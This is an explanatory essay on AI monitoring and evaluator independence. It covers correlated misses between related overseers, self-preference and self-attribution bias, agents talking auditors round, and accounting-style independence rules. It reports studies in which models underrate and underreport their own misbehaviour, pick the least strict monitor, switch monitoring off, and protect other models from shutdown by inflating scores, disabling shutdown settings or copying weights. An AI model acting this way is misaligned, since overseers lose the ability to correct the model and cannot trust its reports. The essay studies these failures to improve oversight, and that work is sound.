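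Yet a company can't ignore what its monitors find. It can find and fix the cause of a problem, as OpenAI did when it rewrote the instructions that had encouraged agents to get around access restrictions. It can also keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to check the results. The second monitor has to miss different cases from the first, because otherwise a model that learns to get past one will get past both.

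### Could a related overseer understand the model better?

A model from the same family as an agent may follow the agent's reasoning better, especially if the agent writes in shorthand or uses unfamiliar tools. This would lower the overseer's own miss rate in the joint-miss formula, which could outweigh a higher correlation.

Suppose one overseer misses 10 per cent of violations and a second is added to check the same cases. If the second is a closely related model that also misses 10 per cent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the two together miss 5.5 per cent. If it is a less related model that misses 30 per cent, with a correlation of 0.1, the two together miss only 4.4 per cent. At that correlation, the less related model is the better choice until its own miss rate reaches about 40 per cent. An overseer can therefore be much worse on its own and still be more useful as a second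 check, but not if it understands very little of what it reads.

The evidence doesn't settle which case is more realistic. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, GPT-4o effectively monitored o3-mini, a stronger model, so an overseer doesn't always need to match the ability of the model it checks. But both were OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show whether an equally weak model from another company would have monitored o3-mini as well.

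A fair test would give the same transcripts, with the same planted violations, to a related and an unrelated overseer of similar general ability. Researchers would set both to the same false-positive rate and compare them only on the violations that the first overseer had missed. If the related model caught more of these, the objection would be right, at least for that agent and those kinds of violation. If it caught more violations overall but fewer of those the first overseer had missed, it would be more useful as a replacement for the first overseer than as an addition to it.

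For this test, researchers would need about 60 violations that the first overseer missed to distinguish reliably between a second overseer that catches 45 per cent of them and one that catches 70 per cent. If the first overseer misses one violation in ten, they would need to plant about 600.

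## Do models go easier on themselves and on related models?

An overseer can miss a fault because it makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees. It may also notice the fault but judge it too mildly because of whose work it is. Suppose a coding agent switches off a security check to get its program running, and a monitor built on the same model gives this a risk score of 2 out of 10 when a careful engineer would give it an 8. The company can't tell from the score why the monitor was so mild, and it needs to know the reason before it can fix the problem.

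### Four reasons for a mild verdict

A monitor might favor code because it resembles what the monitor would have written. This is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. The monitor might also show self-attribution bias, the tendency to judge an action more mildly when it appears in the conversation as something the model itself has just done.

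The agent might also have written that the check was broken and served no purpose, and the monitor might have believed it. The agent would then have captured the monitor, which would judge events by the agent's account of them. Or the monitor might have understood the danger and kept quiet to protect the agent. Only this last case is collusion, because the monitor knowingly works against the people who rely on it.

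Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the verdict gets harsher.

| Explanation | Change that should make the verdict harsher |
|---|---|
| Self-preference | Swap in equally risky code by an unrelated model |
| Self-attribution bias | Show the same code in a new conversation, as part of a user's message |
| Capture | Remove the agent's explanations and keep its actions |
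| Collusion | Tell the overseer that a bad verdict won't hurt the agent, or that a person will check its work |

Collusion is the hardest to establish because it depends on whether the overseer noticed the violation. Its written reasoning might show that it did, but a colluding model could leave that out. A verdict that changes with the consequences is suspicious, since the transcript is the same either way. But an honest overseer might also require stronger evidence when the penalty is severe, as criminal courts do.

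A monitor can also be lenient with all agents, related or not. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that a judge may decide that a response breaks a rule when given only that rule, but find no violation when given a longer list that includes it. In one example, a chatbot encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it had only that rule, but not when it had OpenAI's full rulebook. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model the researchers tested. If a company gives its monitor a long list of rules and the monitor excuses a related agent, the company should therefore check whether it excuses unrelated agents just as often.

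### How much do models prefer their own work?

Arjun Panickssery and two colleagues published an early and influential study of self-preference in 2024. It showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to its preference for that text, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Another group soon proposed a simpler explanation, that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. If so, a model acting as a judge could favour its own text, or a related model's, without recognising who wrote it.

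A good model should often prefer its own answer because that answer is often better, which makes bias hard to identify. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses outside judges to address this. Models compared two summaries of the same news article, one of them their own. The researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and dropped any case where the order affected the choice. When a model picked its own summary, the preference counted as legitimate if the outside judges agreed and illegitimate if they preferred the other summary.

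Suppose a judge picks its own summary in 70 of 100 pairs, and the outside judges agree with 55 of those choices. The other 15 count as illegitimate. But the outside judges are also AI models, and models share many errors, so 15 could be too high or too low.

Those 15 choices might not be favouritism either. A model tends to write poor answers to questions it finds hard, and it also finds those answers hard to judge, so it sometimes picks its own poor answer because it can't tell which one is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by having the judge choose between comparable answers when neither is its own. Suppose the judge's summaries in the example are replaced with another model's. If the judge still picks the worse summary in 13 of the 15 cases, only two of the original choices need to be explained by who wrote the summary.

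The researchers applied this control to reproductions of four well-known studies. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44 per cent of the experiments should have shown no bias or a bias in the opposite direction. Some self-preference remained, but much less than earlier work suggested.

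This makes other findings harder to interpret. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models in 2026 and found that more capable ones were no less prone to self-preference, and sometimes more so. Khullar and her co-authors cite a 2025 study in which self-preference caused the most problems on questions the judge had answered wrongly. Uncertainty would produce the same pattern, so that result doesn't show that the judge favored answers because they were its own.

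Evidence of bias towards a model's relatives is also mixed. Khullar and her co-authors describe 2025 research that found this bias among models from the same family. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. Scoring stories is very different from security work, but the result suggests that belonging to the same family doesn't necessarily make a judge very biased.

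Training can create a less visible tie. Tech Times also discusses preference leakage, a problem researchers named in 2025, in which the judge is related to the model that produced the training data for the model being judged. Suppose a company builds a small model from a Chinese developer's open weights and trains it on answers written by Claude. If Claude then judges whether the small model is ready for use, it is grading a model that learned to write like Claude. The two models have different developers and different starting weights, so a buyer who checked only those facts would think the judge was independent.

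### How was the self-attribution experiment done?

Khullar and colleagues avoided comparing good answers with bad ones by keeping the answer the same. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions and changed only where each action appeared in the conversation. Chatbots process a conversation as a series of user and assistant turns, so a model can infer who wrote something from whose turn it is in.

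| Format | What the model sees before it gives a rating |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A new conversation in which the user supplies the action |
| Previous turn | The action in the assistant's last message, followed by the user's request for a rating |
| Same turn | A request to produce the action and rate it in a single reply |

In one task, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and the researchers ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. In another, comments in the code, supposedly from the software's maintainers, encouraged insecure programming. The researchers kept only the patches that followed this advice, then asked models to rate each patch's security or decide whether to approve it. Other tasks involved phishing emails, malware pop-ups and an office assistant that could leak confidential documents. Simpler tests used essays and multiple-choice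 questions.

In the software test, a model rating patches in a new conversation scored a working patch above a failing one 99 per cent of the time. When it rated its own patch in the turn after writing it, the figure fell to 92 per cent, and when it did so in the same turn, to 89 per cent. Ratings rose more for patches that failed than for patches that worked, so a company couldn't correct the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

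In one of the insecure-code settings, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a dangerous patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason longer before rating didn't consistently help.

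### Does telling a model who wrote something have the same effect?

Telling a model that it wrote a piece of code mostly doesn't change how it rates that code. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patch in a new conversation and told them that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The large shifts came when a model had actually produced the patch and the conversation showed it doing so.

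Anthropic has run tests of the weaker kind. In its September 2026 system card, Claude graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user, and was told that either another Claude or a competitor's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude had produced them. Anthropic calls this a small bias, but the first clear one of its kind since Opus 4.7. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 card, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a more noticeable one for the older Haiku 4.5.

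These results are reassuring about a monitor that is merely told it is reading a related model's transcript. They don't cover an agent that reviews its own work before finishing a task, because the test changes only the transcript's label, not where it appears. Khullar's results suggest that most of the bias occurs in the second situation.

### Why would ordinary tests miss this?

Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples, which is convenient because people need to label the examples only once and can use them to compare every new monitor. But the monitor being tested didn't produce those examples. In the software test, models that rated another model's patches kept their 99 per cent accuracy even when the patches appeared in the assistant's turn. The weakness showed up only when they rated patches they had just written.

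Suppose a company plans to block any patch that its agent rates below 5 for correctness. The company tests the rule on 100 faulty patches by another model, and the agent rates 90 of them below 5, so the miss rate is 10 per cent. In use, the agent rates its own faulty patches two points higher. If 30 of the 90 scored between 3 and 5 in the test, equivalent patches by the agent would get through, and the miss rate would be 40 per cent. The company's test could not have shown this because it included only another model's patches.

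The pattern had exceptions. In the phishing and malware scenarios, ratings still shifted towards leniency even though none of the tested models had produced the actions being rated. The bias was weaker and differed between models in the essay and multiple-choice tests, which also mostly used material the tested models hadn't produced. So a company may catch some of the problem by testing a model on other models' output, but it can't rely on this.

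The experiments were also shorter and simpler than the tasks agents usually do. Khullar and her co-authors didn't test conversations with many turns, and they had few examples of a model choosing on its own to do something seriously wrong. The bias could be larger in a ten-hour run, where the model has committed to a plan, or smaller if the action it is judging is far back in the record.

Reviewing a record in its original conversation uses fewer resources than moving it to a new one, for the same reason that self-assessment uses few. But moving the record removes most of the bias that Khullar measured. It wouldn't help against self-preference, because the text stays the same, or against capture, if the agent's explanations move with the record.

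### Can an agent talk its auditor round?

In May 2026 Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, tested whether an AI auditor would keep its first verdict after hearing from the model it was auditing. He used 150 borderline cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what a company should disclose about a model before release. In each case, the audited model had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the written policy.

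The audited model first submitted its decision and evidence, and the auditor gave a private verdict. In most cases the audited model could then reply before the final verdict. Krishnan counted it as a failure when an initially suspicious auditor changed its verdict to compliant, with or without caveats, after a reply that contained no new evidence.

In one case, a model had passed its overall launch test but did worse for some small-business customers. Company policy treated such weaknesses as important unless the company had disclosed them or had an approved way to limit the harm. The auditor noticed that nobody had shown either. The audited model admitted the gap in its reply but argued that the company could certify the model, disclose the weakness and leave the rest to later testing. The auditor's final report found it compliant.

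The auditor wrongly cleared none of the 25 cases in which the audited model couldn't reply. When the model could reply, the auditor wrongly cleared cases 12 per cent of the time. This rate fell to 4 per cent when Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to treat confidence or polish as evidence. The remaining failures were all in the disclosure cases, mostly where the audited model could read the auditor's full reasoning and so could address its specific objection.

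The samples are small, but replies probably did matter. If auditors without a reply also failed 12 per cent of the time, 25 cases in a row without a failure would happen about 4 per cent of the time. The effect of the reminder is less certain. Even if each percentage came from half of the 150 cases, the difference would be nine failures against three, which could plausibly be chance.

People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the small-business example, the policy made an exception for weaknesses the company disclosed, so it was not absurd for an auditor to accept a plan to disclose. Krishnan concedes that an explanation without new evidence can sometimes be a good reason to change one's mind. An auditor that never accepted such explanations would be easy to protect from persuasion, but it would often be wrong.

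He doesn't name the models he used, so the experiment can't show whether an auditor gives in more easily to a related model. It does isolate the effect of the reply better than METR's Hugging Face investigation, because the AI analysts in that investigation read the agents' actions and justifications together.

### Which overseer would a model choose?

In Gujarat, plants chose their own auditors and got lenient ones. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave a similar choice to four AI models: two from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They told the models that, while working, they could report their own misbehaviour to a monitor they chose. Each report named the problem, rated its severity and explained why the model chose that monitor.

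The researchers used 50 cases to provoke each of three kinds of misbehaviour. In the first set, a maths or science question included a hint suggesting an answer, to see whether the model would adopt it. In the second, the hint looked like a leaked solution. The third set included a personal detail, such as the user's age, to see whether the model tailored its advice to it. GPT-5 then read each full session and decided whether there was anything to report.

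When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases they should have. Requiring them to use the monitoring tools at least once raised the average to about 87 per cent. Tying their evaluation to it produced more reports than there were cases, so many of the extra reports were false alarms. The paper concludes that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour.

Among the cases that models reported, GPT-5 rated 478 as medium or high severity, but the models had labelled 474 of those as low. Someone who read every report would still find these cases, but a company that sorted reports by the models' own severity ratings would find them at the end of the list.

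When given a choice between an AI monitor and a human one, most of the models strongly preferred the AI. They explained that it was more efficient and wouldn't burden a person with a minor matter. Golchin and Wetter then offered the AI monitor alongside a junior, a senior and a lead human reviewer. Most reports went to the AI or the junior reviewer, and almost none went to the lead. The researchers concluded that the models chose the monitor they expected to be least strict. They think the models invented the efficiency explanation, because the tool descriptions differed only in the monitor's name and didn't mention cost.

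The models may have known without being told that people's time is expensive. An employee with a minor question would also ask a junior colleague first, and the models had rated nearly everything as minor. The results could therefore reflect a preference for leniency, or the models could have chosen a proportionate response to a problem they badly underrated. Offering them two AI monitors that cost the same, one strict and one lenient, would distinguish these explanations.

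Some of the models also switched monitoring off. In a version where the researchers made the tools fail at first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro disabled monitoring in 47 per cent of runs with two monitors available, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, while the other two models almost never did. Companies don't normally let an agent choose its monitor or turn it off, so these rates don't describe current practice, but they are a reason to keep those restrictions.

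### Do models protect other models from shutdown?

Lenient evaluation is closest to collusion when the overseer knows what a harsh evaluation would lead to. In early 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two campuses of the University of California tested seven models in this situation and called the resulting behaviour peer preservation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes their test, set at a fictional company called OpenBrain, in which one model had to evaluate another or manage the server that held its weights. If the first model did its job properly, the company would shut the other down, and nobody had asked the first model to prevent this.

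All seven models sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown. Some raised the other model's scores above the shutdown threshold, changed a settings file to disable the shutdown, or copied the weights to another server. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Some models graded less honestly when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

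In the most dramatic results, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials for a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97 per cent. A monitor wouldn't usually have the power to do either. Inflated scores matter more for oversight, because a monitor can inflate a score without permission to change anything else.

Google DeepMind had found shortly before that models rarely schemed to preserve themselves once researchers removed wording that stressed the importance of their goal. Song told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such wording. But the scenarios did include information about the models' past relationship with the other model, in some versions as a trust score out of ten. The tested models also protected uncooperative models, though much less than trusted ones. A scenario with a trusted colleague, a threat and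 a means of rescue strongly suggests a story about loyalty, and Song's team lists role-play as a possible explanation.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, repeated parts of the study with five of the models. It mostly confirmed the direction of the results, including the greater protection for trusted peers, but not their size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. With 50 runs per condition, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

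The replication's most useful addition was a test in which the model was told that a low score would get a human employee fired, with the history of the relationship kept the same. Across four models, the researchers found no significant difference between how much the models protected people and how much they protected AI. This supports the view of Peter Wallich, a researcher who wasn't involved in the original study and who had told WIRED that the idea of "model solidarity" was too anthropomorphic, according to *AI models deceive protect their own kind*. A model that protects anyone facing a serious penalty is still a bad overseer, but replacing it with a competitor's model wouldn't help if that model did the same.

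It is harder to say whether the behaviour counts as collusion. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the original study defines peer preservation by what models do and makes no claim about consciousness or social motives. There is some evidence that models know they are disobeying, which is a separate question from why they do it. When Kimi K2.5 copied another model's weights against instructions, its chain of thought nearly always mentioned the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. A small GPT model classified these chains of thought and also scored the inflated reviews, so the figures depend on another AI judge.

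Even if the models knew what they were doing, their behaviour only loosely fits the definition of collusion used here, because the protected model did nothing. Tirole's engineer keeps quiet in return for something, whereas here one model did another a favour that the other hadn't requested and couldn't repay. Offering the overseer a bonus larger than a bribe wouldn't address this behaviour, because there was no bribe. A company might do better to keep the overseer from learning the consequences of its verdict.

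### What has turned up in real use?

Capture has the best evidence from outside planned experiments. The main examples are METR's AI analysts and the Anthropic monitors that accepted Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. Neither case proves that the agents' explanations caused the error, and nobody has published a rate for either problem in ordinary traffic.

The evidence for self-attribution bias comes from experiments, but the conditions that produce it are common, occurring whenever a coding agent checks its own patch before submitting it. A company monitor that reads a finished transcript in a new conversation should mostly avoid the bias. Starting from a new conversation may help explain why fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the original had.

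Nobody has publicly documented a deployed monitor that recognised a violation and hid it to protect another model. Anthropic's search during Mythos Preview's development found no sign of this, but it was more likely to catch clumsy collusion than careful collusion. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents knowingly worked together against their instructions, but they were all working on the same task, and none was assigned to check the others.

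Khullar and her co-authors point out that self-attribution bias can look just like collusion from outside, even in models that almost certainly aren't scheming, so a pattern of mild verdicts doesn't prove collusion. Even proof that a model has no hidden goals wouldn't make its verdicts on itself reliable. A company that finds a monitor excusing its own model could first replay the missed cases in new conversations, then remove the agent's explanations. If the verdicts stay mild for that agent but not for an unrelated one that did the same thing, the company could treat collusion as a serious possibility.

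## Who controls the overseer, and what do independence rules require?

The people who build and run an AI overseer earn fees and have careers to protect, even though the overseer does not. They train it, set the score at which it raises a flag, choose what it reads, pay for its computing and decide who sees its findings. These decisions could make a monitor favor one side even if it judged every transcript fairly. Accountants have had rules about this kind of influence for decades, and lawmakers and evaluators are now writing similar rules for AI.

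### Who makes the decisions?

A company may monitor its own AI agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An outside evaluator may use the developer's model to investigate the developer, as METR did with Sol. Or a vendor may sell an agent together with the tool that monitors it.

| Decision | In-house monitor | Outside evaluator using the developer's model | Vendor selling both agent and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
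| Who trains the overseer? | The developer | The developer | The vendor |
| Who sets its instructions and thresholds? | The developer | The evaluator | Mostly the vendor |
| Who chooses what it reads? | The developer | The evaluator, from records the developer supplies | The vendor designs this, and the customer decides where to use the agent |
| Who pays for the computing? | The developer | The developer, if it gives free credits | The customer |
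| Who decides what to publish? | The developer | The evaluator, after any redactions | The vendor for its own tests |

When oversight is in-house, one company makes all five decisions, and even small ones can matter a lot. Suppose a monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10, and people read everything that scores 6 or more. In one week they read 1,000 transcripts, which include eight of the ten real violations. If a manager raises the threshold to 8, they read only 200 transcripts and miss three more violations, although nobody has changed the model. The manager will notice the saving immediately but may never learn about the three violations.

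An outside evaluator writes its own questions, but the developer can still withdraw the model or change it during the evaluation. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may also be able to read the evaluator's queries and learn what the evaluator suspects.

Anthropic, for example, supplies both a coding agent and its monitor, auto mode, which decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead. Customers notice every needless interruption but seldom notice a dangerous action that got through, so their complaints will tend to push the vendor towards leniency, although the fear of a public disaster pushes it towards strictness.

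Anthropic let an outside organization, Apollo Research, test this monitor. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes how Apollo inserted failures into real coding sessions, looked for weaknesses and recommended improvements, which Anthropic made. Apollo also sells its own oversight product, Watcher, and plans to apply lessons from such tests to it. Apollo could gain customers by finding faults in a vendor's monitor, but it also needs vendors to keep giving it access.

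### How do accountants handle the same problem?

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after publishing misleading accounts, and in 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act bars auditors of listed companies from selling their clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing financial information systems. It also requires independent directors, not managers, to hire, pay and supervise the auditor.

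Many other countries base their rules on the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or IESBA. The code describes a self-review threat, the danger that accountants won't properly evaluate work that they or others in their firm did earlier. An auditor who designed a client's payment system, for example, may be too ready to trust it. For listed companies and other public interest entities, the code forbids auditors from providing services that might create this threat.

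The idea applies naturally to AI. An evaluation guide from Anthropic lists "circular AI-as-judge", where a model grades its own work or that of related models, as a common fault. It is harder to decide what corresponds to the accountant's firm. If it is the model family, a developer could comply by building its monitor from a different family. If it is the developer, every in-house monitor reviews its own firm's work, however well the monitor performs. The accounting rule covers even colleagues who have never met, so the developer seems the closer match, which would make an in-house monitor an internal control rather than an audit.

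It is unclear how the rule applies to errors that models from competing companies share. Accountants at different firms also learn from the same textbooks, and the code doesn't treat that as a conflict of interest.

Advice can create a self-review threat too. Apollo expects to run tests like the one on auto mode periodically, so it may later test changes it recommended. Accountants still allow an auditor to point out a weakness and suggest a remedy, but not to design or install the remedy.

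The IESBA code also limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client. If a public-interest client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for five years in a row, the firm normally has to stop auditing that client. A fee limit works badly when an evaluator receives computing instead of money. METR used $400,000 in OpenAI credits, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments it said it had raised in the six months to August 2026. By that measure METR hardly depended on OpenAI, but its investigation relied heavily on Sol.

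Rotation is meant to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. Sarbanes–Oxley requires the lead audit partner to step aside after five years, and the IESBA code after seven. Rotation makes sense for people who work inside an AI company, but it is unclear what should rotate when the overseer is a model. A fresh copy contains no record of earlier reviews, but every copy has had the same training.

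Replacing a monitor model with its successor may not make it more independent. Major releases come roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so a monitor could change several times a year and still come from the same developer. Frequent changes would also make it harder to tell whether a rise in flags came from worse agents or a stricter monitor.

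Internal audit probably fits AI monitoring best. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, and check whether its controls work. They could test whether a monitor covers the right traffic, and ask who changed its threshold and why. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. A team of employees only exposes fewer secrets but raises more doubts about independence.

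They also expect an audit of logging and monitoring to stay valid longer than a test of a model, because logging and monitoring systems change more slowly than models. That may be too optimistic for AI monitors, given how regularly Anthropic changed its filters.

International auditing standards also cover outside auditors who rely on a client's internal auditors. The outside auditors must assess how competent and objective the internal ones are, redo some of their work, and take sole responsibility for the final opinion. METR was in a similar position with Sol. But outside auditors judge objectivity partly by whom the internal auditors report to, and a model has no reporting line that could protect it from the managers who control it.

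### What do current rules require?

Laws and pledges differ in whether anyone outside the company has to check it.

| Rule | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required, but developers must disclose how they use third parties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No independent audit required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit |
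| EU AI Act | In force | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models or appoint independent experts |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Great American AI Act | Proposed in the US | Licensed verifiers |
| White House accord | Pledge by companies | Independent external auditors or evaluators |

Under SB 53, large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. These requirements put some pressure on developers, but they give nobody the right to inspect developers' monitors.

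SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits. If developers keep releasing major models every 110 days, each could release about three between audits. An audit will therefore be more useful if it examines the company's controls as well as a particular model.

The EU code relies partly on oversight inside the company. Its commitment 8 requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can give this role to employees or outsiders. The code also calls for outside evaluations but allows exceptions, for instance if a developer has searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

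Under the Great American AI Act, verifiers would hold licences that they could lose. Gujarat's auditors also held revocable certificates, but these did little to keep their reports honest before anyone rechecked their measurements. A licence gives verifiers little incentive to be honest if nobody is likely to discover a bad audit.

The White House accord depends on what companies accept as independent evaluation. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this claim plausible and welcomed the choice of assessors. But he pointed out that the agreements didn't give evaluators the same access employees have, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised.

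Neither SB 53 nor the EU code has a specific rule on whether evaluators may use the developer's own models. The EU code comes closest, defining independent evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator that can't finish its work without the developer's model seems operationally dependent. Financial auditors also use their clients' computer systems, as a developer could point out, but those systems mostly supply the auditor's evidence, whereas a model like Sol also selects which evidence the auditor reads.

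Auditors in Illinois will probably face the same problem, because they will have far more transcripts than people can read. An auditor who won't use the client's model to read them may have to send the client's confidential records to a competitor's model or use a weaker model.

### What have companies and evaluators agreed to?

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence. Independence here means holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic also wants evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks and the freedom to publish what they find.

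Anthropic offers three levels of access. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow study and must approve publication. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR's staff have the highest level of access, which is much like an employee's. Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of information, and it has the final say on what qualifies, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

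Even METR doesn't normally see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic says it withholds the details of how its models are built because evaluators also work with its competitors, a leak would be damaging, and such details seldom matter for assessing risk. But they could matter here, because an evaluator may need them to work out how closely a monitor is related to the agent it watches. Anthropic says it can approve exceptions when the information is highly relevant.

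Who should pay for evaluation is less settled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a harsh evaluation could hurt its sales if much of that work involves Claude.

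Evaluators have proposed stricter conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations, opposes ownership of evaluators by frontier AI companies, other significant business between them, and any payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for embedding several organisations in each company, all free to disclose where they disagree. The network had already published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

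Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they evaluate or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or hope to join. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous four years. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed the talks elsewhere, so readers could take them into account, but the checklist missed an obvious conflict.

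He also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. The same issue would arise if OpenAI used a Claude model to monitor its agents, because a competitor would have trained the overseer.

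Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. The US accounting profession also largely regulated itself until Sarbanes–Oxley created a board to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms.

### Must a monitor prove that it can be trusted?

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with much closer access than outsiders usually get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access has limits, but OpenAI agreed to let Apollo disclose them publicly.

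Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) apply this to monitors. They want developers to show, among other things, that monitors cover all internal use, would detect an AI operating inside the company but outside its control, and are themselves trusted.

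Detecting attacks well doesn't show that a monitor can be trusted. It could catch every attack that testers planted and still keep quiet when a copy of itself did something similar for its own reasons. AI control researchers often trust a model because it seems too weak to work against them successfully. A company that uses its strongest model as the monitor can't make that argument and needs other evidence. Anthropic's few tests of whether Mythos Preview would report another copy of itself were only a start.

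Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, doubts that there is much to audit yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Accountants can compare a company's books with accounting standards, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would undermine human control. Apollo's claims partly meet her objection, because an evaluator can measure what share of traffic a monitor reads, but there is no accepted test for whether the monitor is trustworthy.

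### Does closeness bring access or dependence?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work closely with developers. According to the paper, tests of only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and they reveal little about the company's monitors or its response to warnings. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nearly all of this requires the developer's cooperation.

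METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is good evidence that private material can change an evaluator's mind. 春夏冬 reports that the internal version included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They thought the overall risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

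The reviewers learned this without working inside Anthropic, so the example supports giving evaluators private documents more than having them work inside the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also reviewed part of an earlier risk report from outside. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Working inside should help most with things that no document mentions, such as a monitor that staff have learned to ignore.

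Access doesn't guarantee good evidence either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If an evaluator tests an unreleased model, or uses one to analyse test results, nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

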